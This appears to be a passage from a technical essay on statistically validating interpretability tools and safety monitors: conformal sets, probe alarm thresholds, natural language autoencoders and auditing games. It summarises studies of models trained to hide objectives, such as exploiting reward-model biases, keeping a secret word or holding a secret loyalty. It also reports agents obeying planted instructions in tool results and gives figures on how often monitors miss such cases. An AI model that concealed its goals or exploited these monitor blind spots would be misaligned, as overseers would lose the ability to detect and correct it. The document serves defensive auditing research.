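The 90% is an average over features. If 80% of features are easy and their sets always contain the right label, the sets for the other 20% can miss it half the time and the average is still 90%. The developer can't tell from this average which group the code-editing feature belongs to. Ideally the guarantee would hold for each individual input, but *ConformalHDC* (2026) notes that this is often infeasible unless there are very few possible inputs.

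The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 99 independent calibration features, the true long-run coverage of nominal 90% sets has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so one developer's sets might contain the right label 87% of the time and another's 93%. A developer who builds 95% sets for 1,000 features should expect about 50 of those sets to miss the right label.

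Exchangeability is hard to satisfy. The developer in the example chose this feature because it behaved oddly during testing, while the 99 calibration features are probably ones that people found easy to label. If odd features are harder to label, the real error rate is higher than the stated one. The developer could fix this by picking calibration features at random from those that testing flagged, though establishing what each one means would take work. Model organisms are another source of known answers, but a planted flaw may leave a clearer trace than one that arose by accident.

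The trusted labels also have to describe the model correctly. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) discusses this problem for probes that detect whether a model treats a statement as true. An annotator can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but if the model never came across Bissau in training, that label records what people know and not what the model has learned. For a label like concealment, annotators have no such reference to check. If the calibration labels are only annotators' opinions, the sets have 90% coverage of the labels annotators would have given, which may not be true of the model.

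The tool's list may also omit the right explanation. A label that the tool never proposed has a confidence of 0 and hence a score of 1. If the right labels for five of the 99 calibration features were missing from the list, the 95th smallest score would be 1, and the proper 95% set for any new feature would include every possible label. Discarding those five features as failed runs would make the sets much smaller, but their guarantee would then apply only to features whose right label the tool does propose.

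Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that a probe can be confident in a wrong category when the right one is missing. They wrote statements with no truth value for a model to know, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are made up. A probe with only the categories true and false confidently classified such statements as one or the other, even with conformal prediction added. Their own probe, which they tested on 16 open language models, has a third category, neither. It returns several categories when it is uncertain and none when a statement is too unusual for any of them.

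An empty set can't occur in the coding example at these thresholds, because when three confidences add up to 1, at least one must be a third or more. It could occur with a longer list of candidates, and the report should then read "none of these explanations fits", not "nothing found".

### Rare and dangerous features

Suppose only four of the 99 calibration features are about concealment. Four calibration scores lie above the 95% threshold, and they could all belong to those four features. A method with 95% coverage overall might therefore miss concealment every time.

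The developer can fix this by calibrating each label separately, as *ConformalHDC* describes. They compute the threshold for concealment from concealment features alone, and include that label in a feature's set whenever its score is below the threshold. The guarantee then covers the cases that matter most, because a feature that is about concealment will have that label in its set with the chosen probability.

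This takes a minimum number of concealment cases. The highest threshold that $n$ cases can supply is their largest score, and a new exchangeable case exceeds the largest of $n$ others with probability $1/(n+1)$. The error rate can't be lower than that, so

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{n+1}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

The developer needs at least 9 concealment features for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With exactly 9, the hardest case sets the threshold, so one mislabelled feature could push the threshold close to 1.

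With fewer cases, Qian and colleagues set the threshold to infinity, so the label always stays in the set. With only four cases, the developer would have to list concealment for every feature, at both 90% and 95%. That is uninformative, but it seems the right default for a dangerous label, because the developer can remove the label only by collecting more cases.

Pooling is a less demanding option. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies a related method to AI agents' tool calls (their requests to other software). It gives each kind of field in a call its own threshold and error budget, and pools the high-risk kinds that it can't certify individually. A developer could similarly pool concealment with other worrying labels. The guarantee would then be an average over the pool, so good coverage of a common, easily recognised label could offset poor coverage of concealment.

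That method calculates its error rate by dividing the number of harmful fields it allows through by the number of all fields, including harmless ones. If only 1% of the calibration fields were harmful, a system that allowed everything would have an error rate of about 1%, well within a 5% budget. For a rare danger, the developer should ask how often the method misses it when it is present.

### Bootstrap Explanation

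Trusted labels are expensive. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proposes a method for getting coverage without them, called Bootstrap Explanation. It starts from a fixed list of concepts and a probing dataset, a collection of inputs with a record of which concepts each contains. An ordinary labelling method picks the concept that best matches a neuron's activity. One measure of the match is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent.

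Bootstrap Explanation repeats this on resampled data:

1. Draw $K$ new datasets of the same size from the probing data, with replacement.
2. Run the labelling method on each and record the winning concept.
3. Starting with the most frequent winner, add concepts to the set until together they account for a chosen number of the $K$ wins.

In the invented example, role-play might win 70 of 100 runs, evaluation awareness 26 and concealment 4. If the labels in the set must have at least 95 wins in total, the set would contain role-play and evaluation awareness, which have 96.

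The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The right concept must be on the list, and its true match with the neuron must beat every other concept's by at least some margin $\Delta$. The right concept then wins whenever the data put every concept's match within $\Delta/2$ of its true value. For accuracy, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this fails. With $n$ probe inputs and $|C|$ concepts, the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept is at most

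$$p = 2\,|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}.$$

With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 concepts, a margin of 0.05 gives $p = 2000 \times e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.7%. A margin of 0.04 gives 67%. A margin of 0.03 gives 22, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. At that margin, the developer would need about 28,000 inputs to bring $p$ back to 0.7%.

Nobody knows the true margin in practice, but it must be small for rare concepts. If two concepts each appear in 1% of inputs, they differ on at most 2% of inputs, so their accuracies can differ by at most 0.02. Concealment and the labels it competes with are presumably rare in ordinary text. Even at the maximum margin of 0.02, reducing the error to 1% would require about 61,000 inputs. Switching to recall or AUROC probably won't help much, because Yan and colleagues find that both converge slowly for rare concepts.

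The step from one run to a set of concepts has a further problem. Let $k(S)$ be the number of runs won by concepts in the set $S$. In the December 2025 version, Theorem 4.1 gives the bound

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i},$$

where $c^*$ is the right concept. The upper limit of the sum falls as $k(S)$ rises, so the guarantee weakens as the set grows, although adding concepts to a set can't make it less likely to contain the right one. With 100 runs and $p = 0.7\%$, a set that accounts for 95 wins would have guaranteed coverage of 99.9%. A set with 99 wins would have 47%, and a set containing every concept that ever won would have zero.

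The correct upper limit seems to be $k(S)-1$. If the right concept is outside the set, all $k(S)$ wins inside it are errors, so if there are at most $k(S)-1$ errors, the right concept must be inside. The mistake appears to come from the appendix, which sums the probabilities of at most $t$ correct runs, while the proof requires at least $t$.

Even the corrected formula is too optimistic, because it treats the runs as independent when all the resamples come from the same probing data. If those data happen to clearly favour a wrong concept, nearly every resample will favour it too. The developer could make the runs independent by splitting the data into ten separate parts, but each part would have only 1,000 inputs, and the formula would then give no guarantee for margins below about 0.12.

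The result for a single run does hold. Under the two assumptions, with a margin of 0.05, the top concept on the original data is right at least 99.3% of the time, but with a margin that wide there is little need for a set. When the margin is narrow and a set would be useful, the theory gives no useful guarantee. Bootstrap Explanation's output is better read as a measure of stability, similar to a modal share in which only the data vary.

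Measuring stability by resampling takes little extra computation. In one test, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time, because the slowest step, computing the activations, happens once. Yan and colleagues ran two labelling methods on three image models, and the results varied a lot.

| Image model | Average share of runs won by the top concept | Average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs |
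|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% and 79% | 3.1 and 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% and 91% | 5.9 and 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% and 28% | 5.6 and 7.0 |

The first figure in each cell is for the method CLIP-Dissect and the second is for NetDissect. All of these experiments use vision models, for which datasets with annotated concepts are common. For a concept like concealment in text, someone would first have to build an annotated dataset.

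*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a comparable guarantee for circuits. It repeats circuit discovery on versions of a dataset with some examples deleted, and abstains on components whose place in the circuit is unstable. The remaining circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. This guarantee, too, covers only stability relative to one dataset, not correctness.

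### Conformal sets for models built from named concepts

Trusted labels are easier to get for models whose designers chose the concepts in advance. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts concepts that people have named, such as stripes, then uses only those to predict an answer, such as zebra. In 2024, Qian and colleagues used conformal prediction to build sets that contain an image's true concepts with a chosen probability, and carried that uncertainty over to the final answer.

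Sets for concepts and for answers can contradict each other if each is calibrated separately. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) removes these contradictions for models that reason from concepts to answers by explicit rules. Suppose a model reads two handwritten digits and adds them. The set for the first digit is {3, 5}, the set for the second is {4}, and the set for the sum is {7, 8}. No pair of these digits adds up to 8, so the method removes 8. It also removes 5, because 5 and 4 add up to 9, which isn't in the set of sums. This leaves 3, 4 and 7. A single pass is always enough, and if the rules are correct, it never removes the true concepts and answer when the original sets contained them. If the rules are imperfect, the guaranteed coverage falls in proportion.

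It is unclear whether anyone could write such rules for a language model's features. But Bortolotti and colleagues' method of dividing the error budget carries over directly, and it helps when two labels are both right, which the coding example has so far assumed doesn't happen. The developer can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question. To have all three answers right 90% of the time, it gives each question a third of the 10% error budget, which raises the minimum for each from 9 calibration cases to 29.

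Even when a model's concepts have names, we still need to check what they mean. Bortolotti and colleagues note that models with named concepts, when trained without concept labels, often learn concepts that don't match the human ones and still give correct final answers. Their concept predictions can then be confident but wrong.

### Setting the alarm threshold for a probe

Using a probe to raise alarms requires choosing a threshold score. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to this problem. It can limit the average rate of any error, such as false alarms, that only gets more frequent as the threshold moves in one direction.

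Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that score a language model's response at every step while the model is still writing. Low scores mean danger, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below $\epsilon$, they choose

$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon\right\},$$

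where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of $n$ safe calibration responses that would have set off the alarm. With 99 safe responses and a 5% target, the threshold may produce at most four false alarms among them. The same method can limit missed detections instead, using unsafe calibration responses and the smallest threshold that qualifies. Lowering one kind of error raises the other.

This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer usually calibrates once and then has to live with the threshold. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the error rate stays below the target with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how many independent safe cases it takes to set any threshold at all. The chance that all $m$ cases score below the level that only a share $\alpha$ of safe cases exceed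 is $(1-\alpha)^m$. That chance must be no more than $\delta$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence, so

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Permitted error rate | Minimum cases, average guarantee | Minimum cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

The stricter guarantee makes alarms rarer. In one of Gao's experiments, with 100 safe calibration cases and a 5% target, it allowed one false alarm among those cases, whereas the average guarantee would have allowed four.

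Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch much. In the experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, the conformal thresholds kept false alarms within their targets on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, but detection depended on the score. The monitors caught nearly all harmful responses when a separate scoring model had been trained for the task, but fewer than 80% when the scores came from a more general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues took only one signal from the monitored model itself, the probabilities it assigned to its own words, and this did much worse. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, it detected around 50% of wrong answers, compared with over 90% for an external scorer.

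Gao tested probes on activations, which is closer to an interpretability team's situation, and found that a monitor with a good AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. One monitor, which combined activations with the text, detected high-stakes inputs with an AUROC of 0.957, but at a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms it caught only 64% of those inputs. A similar monitor for predicting refusals had an AUROC of 0.935 and caught 72% of refusals. Activations still improved detection, since monitors without them caught only 38% of high-stakes inputs and 61% of refusals.

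The results were worse for an AI agent that read tool results containing planted malicious instructions. One probe distinguished attempts in which the agent would obey from those in which it would not with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao set thresholds on other activation-based monitors for a 10% false alarm rate, and the actual rates were 18.7% and 20%. If the calibration and test cases had been exchangeable, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been about 0.2%. Only the users' tasks differed between calibration and testing, while the agent and the code stayed the same. A developer who calibrates on data from internal testing will probably see a bigger change at release.

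In a fourth experiment, with an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent safe calibration cases, fewer than the minimum of 29. The rule therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would have looked like a success. For the weaker average guarantee, 23 cases would have been enough even with a 5% target.

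Gao also points out that a monitor has to be calibrated on the same unit that people review. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the coding model edits a file. Over ten independent edits in a harmless session, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If people review whole sessions, the developer should therefore calibrate on the most suspicious score from each safe session.

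These experiments are fairly small. The two on agents used one layer of one model with 7 billion parameters, and the one on planted instructions had 38 positive test cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. They show that an AUROC is not a substitute for a tested threshold, but they are too small to estimate how often such probes fail.

### What a report should contain

Gao proposes that any claim about an alarm specify eight things: what the monitor predicts, what information a rival method could have used, which cases count as the same case, when the monitor reads the model, what unit an alarm applies to, which rival it was compared with, how the threshold was calibrated, and how serious errors are. An explanation set needs a somewhat different list, which should include the calibration data, since the coverage figure means little without them, and explanations that nobody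 considered for the candidate list. The labelling tool can't supply these explanations, so a person who knows the model has to write them, preferably someone who did not build the candidate list.

For the invented coding model, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What does the feature that activates while the model edits code represent? |
| Explanation set | Role-play, evaluation awareness, concealment |
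| Coverage | 95% on average over features; fixed before the tool ran |
| Sensitivity to the error rate | Concealment enters the set at any coverage above 92% |
| Calibration data | 99 features of the same model version, with the source of each trusted label |
| Coverage for dangerous labels | None for concealment, which had 4 calibration cases and needs at least 19 |
| Known departures from exchangeability | Testers picked this feature because it looked odd; the calibration features were easier to label |
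| Stability | Flip rate of 0.51 across ten specifications |
| Never on the candidate list | A reaction to a discrepancy in the code; a reaction to the formatting of the test; two of the listed labels at once |

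## Testing which explanation is right and how much each result should count

The 95% explanation set for the invented coding model still contains all three labels: role-play, evaluation awareness and concealment. The developer can run further tests to choose between them. A test helps if some result would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others.

### Updating the probabilities

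Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change the probability of each explanation. For explanation $H_i$ and result $E$,

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the probability of explanation $H_i$ before the test, and the likelihood $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of result $E$ if $H_i$ is true.

Suppose the developer amplifies the feature on ordinary coding requests. The model starts to write in the voice of a character, and its summaries of its edits stay accurate. The developer then estimates how likely this result would be if each label were correct.

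| Label | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.89 |
| Evaluation awareness | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Concealment | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.505, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

A likelihood ratio can also be used to compare two explanations at a time. The result is 18 times as probable under role-play (0.90) as under concealment (0.05). Multiplying the prior odds of 2.5 to 1 by 18 gives odds of 45 to 1 in favor of role-play. If the ratio is close to 1, the result should hardly change anyone's mind, however striking it looks.

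The 0.05 likelihood is the weak point, because the developer has only four features known to be about concealment. Even if steering produced this result in none of the four, the true likelihood could be as high as 0.53 at 95% confidence, since $0.47^4$ is about 0.05. The probability of concealment would then be 18% instead of 2%. Justifying 0.05 at the same confidence would take 59 concealment features, none of which gave the result.

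The starting probabilities need support too. A labelling tool's confidences can serve as probabilities only if they are calibrated, so that labels with a confidence of 0.20, for example, are right about 20% of the time. Many interpretability scores aren't meant to be read as probabilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20% evaluation awareness from their method does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

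Bayes' rule also divides all the probability among the explanations on the list, even if the right one is missing. The developer could add a row for "something else". If that row had a prior of 0.10 and a likelihood of 0.50, its probability would still be about 0.10 after the steering test.

### Four follow-up tests

The easiest test is to predict when the feature will be active on new inputs, since this only requires running the model on more text. The developer should pick inputs for which the labels lead to different predictions.

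| New input | Role-play | Evaluation awareness | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that gives the model a character to play, with nothing to hide | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| An obvious benchmark problem with no character | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A request to leave one change out of a summary for a colleague | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

All three labels probably predict that the feature will activate on inputs that resemble the original, so those inputs cannot show which label is right. The third input may also be a poor test, because hiding something on request may look different inside the model from hiding something unprompted. Even perfect predictions would show only when the feature is active. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) argues that work which stops here has produced candidates rather than findings, because it has not established that the model uses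 the feature.

Steering and ablation test for use, and they cost more because the developer has to try several strengths and compare many outputs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a good example of a confounded steering test and a better one. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The natural language autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to finish with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description so that it was about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference:

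$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}, \qquad \Delta = \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}.$$

With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This may not show that the model had a plan, since the edit contained the word "mouse" and might have just made that word more likely. The second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention odd numbers. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was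 larger than with a random direction. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

A second tool can reveal that a result came from a quirk of the first, but developers can easily give agreement between tools too much weight. Suppose two tools that read activations each return a result with the likelihoods in the table above. After the first result, the probability of concealment is 2%. If the developer treats the second result as independent, that probability falls to about 0.1%. But if both tools respond to the same trace in the same activations, the second would have agreed with the first whether or not the model was concealing anything, and the probability should stay at 2%. The right likelihood for the second result is its probability given both the explanation and the first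 result, $P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)$, which developers rarely know.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between their descriptions and sparse autoencoder features. This is some evidence that the descriptions are not entirely made up, but both methods use the same activations, so evidence from outside the activations should count for more. In one case, descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found data that matched.

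The last test is to change the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the explanation is right. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs such experiments automatically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

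Behavioural tests can be expensive when they need realistic scenarios. An investigation like this one cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, so a developer may want to run it first. An edit can accidentally change two things, and Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their candidate experiments for that reason. Some explanations also have no clean edit that would test them. For example, it is hard to change whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested while keeping everything else about the prompt the same.

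Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to check whether interpretability tools help predict behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also query one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. For Gemma, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all settings, and every confidence interval included zero.

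The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This counts against tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering or ablation, because these would have come close to running the experiment itself. Their test also used behaviours that a prompt edit can explain, so nobody really needs an interpretability tool for them. Still, if a tool doesn't help in these cases, there is little reason to trust it in harder ones.

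### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders deserve a closer look because their output is the easiest to over-trust. The half that turns activations into text produces nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin by training it, and the half that turns text back into activations, on summaries that another model wrote. They then train with reinforcement learning. The first half writes several descriptions $z$ of an activation $h$, and each one earns a reward based on how well the second half recovers the activation:

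$$r(h,z) = -\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2.$$

A penalty for drifting too far from the initial version helps keep the descriptions readable. Nothing in the reward requires them to be true.

The researchers measured accuracy on five tasks where they already knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the version for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. To measure invented detail, they had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract every checkable claim the descriptions made about the input text and judge whether it was true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

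On average, deleting true claims hurt the second half's ability to recover the activation more than deleting false ones, which fits the expectation that false claims should not help recovery. But the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this claim by claim on a released natural language autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. Changing a specific claim to a false alternative made recovery worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. This figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But recovery survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the score seems to depend on the gist of a description and not on its details.

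Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing whole accounts. The true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a fluent account that differed in one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons of the second kind and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. A human reader would probably do worse, because the comparison used the real activation, which no reader can see. Šekrst and Geld likewise argue in principle that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

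The coding example needs this kind of fine distinction. A tool that picks the correct explanation from two similar ones 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. If it favoured role-play over concealment, the odds of role-play would rise only from 2.5:1 to about 3.8:1.

The two halves might also develop a private code, in which words no longer mean what they seem to. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic text whose facts were known exactly. The evidence from real models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lost little accuracy when they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and Denamganaï also found no sign of a code when testing a rewrite that preserved meaning.

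Better training can reduce made-up claims in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then for 50 more steps that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, as judged by another model. The added steps substantially improved accuracy on claims that could be checked against the text. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly because they became vague.

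Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble an auditor's work. In one, Qwen answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, and the natural language autoencoder's description of its activations had to reveal whether a misleading hint had caused the mistake. Performance did not improve after the first 100 training steps, or with any of their changes to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. In another test, Qwen guessed facts such as a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was even more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a capable model might not need the descriptions.

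Karvonen and colleagues question how much these tools add even in suggesting explanations for other methods to test, which is the usual defence of them. They described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained, left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have made the guesses easier. The tools may also still be useful for finding odd behaviour in a large collection of transcripts, which this experiment did not test.

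### Alarms for rare problems

Probes give a score instead of a description, so their error rates are easier to measure, but people often misread those rates. Suppose a probe flags 90% of sessions in which the coding model does something bad and 1% of harmless ones. If 1 session in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 sessions include 100 bad ones. The probe flags 90 of those and 999 harmless sessions, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are right.

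This is still useful, because reviewers have to read 1,089 sessions instead of 100,000. But someone who took a single alarm as proof of misconduct would usually be wrong. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that it is that low, the developer would need about 3,300 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

Published error rates for probes vary widely. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat. If 1 in 1,000 responses were deceptive, about 9% of the probe's alarms would be correct. The best of Gao's 2026 monitors for high-stakes inputs caught 64% of them at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. At that false-alarm rate, if 1 in 1,000 inputs were high-stakes, about 1.3% of the monitor's alarms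 would be correct.

These rates may not hold after further training. In Dingeto's experiments, probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still in the activations, and a linear correction fitted on activations from before and after that training restored performance in all nine cases. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore has to recheck its probes, even if the model's behaviour seems to have changed little.

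A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If a check with the same error rates, but based on different evidence, also flags a session, the probability that the session is bad rises from 8% to 89%. A second probe on the same activations would raise it much less.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose instead that the developer looks for a hidden flaw and finds nothing. Assume that 5% of comparable models have such a flaw, and that the tool finds 60% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Among 1,000 models, 50 have the flaw and the tool misses 20 of them. It correctly clears 855 of the 950 sound models. So 20 of the 875 models with a clean result have the flaw:

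$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.90} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The clean result roughly halves the risk from 5%, whereas an alarm would raise it to 24%, so the tool's alarms are much stronger evidence than its clean results. Even with no false alarms, the risk after a clean result would still be 2.1%. To lower it to 0.5%, the tool would have to find about 91% of flaws.

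If two tools with these error rates missed flaws independently, using both would reduce the risk to about 1%. Running the same tool twice would probably reduce it much less, because the second run would tend to miss the same flaws.

The detection rate also depends on where and how the tool reads the model. To save money, Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a window of text and described the average. For models that kept a secret word, wider windows made the word harder to find, because it was mostly revealed by descriptions of activations at the very start of the reply. For models that had invented a fact, wider windows helped until they extended beyond the invented passage. A developer who does not know what form a flaw takes cannot choose the best window, and a detection rate measured with one window does not apply to another.

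The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generate about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, which makes it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A report that such a tool found nothing concerning should therefore state what share of the transcript the tool read.

### Validating a tool on planted flaws

Developers usually estimate a detection rate, such as the 60% in this calculation, on model organisms, whose flaws they planted themselves. A few successes are weak evidence that the rate is high. If a tool finds each flaw with probability $p$, it finds $n$ in a row with probability $p^n$, so $n$ straight successes rule out only values of $p$ below $0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence.

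| Straight successes | Detection rate is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A developer that wants to show a 90% detection rate needs 29 successes in 29 tests, or 45 in 46 if it allows one miss. With three successes in three tests, it can show only a 37% rate, and a clean result lowers a 5% risk only to about 3.6%.

These figures assume that the planted flaws are a random sample of the flaws the developer worries about. Karvonen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. For example, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. Natural misbehaviour usually has a cause in the prompt, so the active concepts don't look out of place. This probably explains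 why the tools did well on planted flaws in earlier work but failed to help with natural behaviour in their study.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, show how strong such traces can be. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions trained to hide a word, then turned the difference into a text description. This recovered the hidden word for most of the models. The method requires the original model, which a developer auditing its own fine-tuned model would normally have.

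### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. In the best-known example, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the reward model, the system that scored its answers in training, would rate highly. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This is evidence that access matters. But because all three teams found the same flaw, the result does not justify even the 37% bound for a range of flaws.

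Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors, using the model from Marks and colleagues, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Marks and colleagues had trained this model on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An agent won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting known biases.

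Agents with a natural language autoencoder could win without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they pointed to individual biases, such as one about chocolate, and missed the idea that connected them. But the natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of biases the agents found. It also did not help agents that could search only the first-stage training data, which found the fictional study almost immediately by searching for phrases like "reward model".

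The scoring somewhat favoured evidence from the model's internals. The researchers extended an earlier rubric because they thought it gave such evidence too little credit. They checked the grader against 22 reports that two of them had scored by hand, but the win rates are not comparable with those from earlier studies.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on one flaw by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

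| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing answers begun by the auditor, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use another model to generate a wide range of prompts, without looking inside the target model. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

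The method used to plant the behaviours mattered as much as the choice of tool. The best tool found 86.6% of behaviours in one group of models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. Developers could therefore report a high or low detection rate for the same tool depending on how they made their model organisms.

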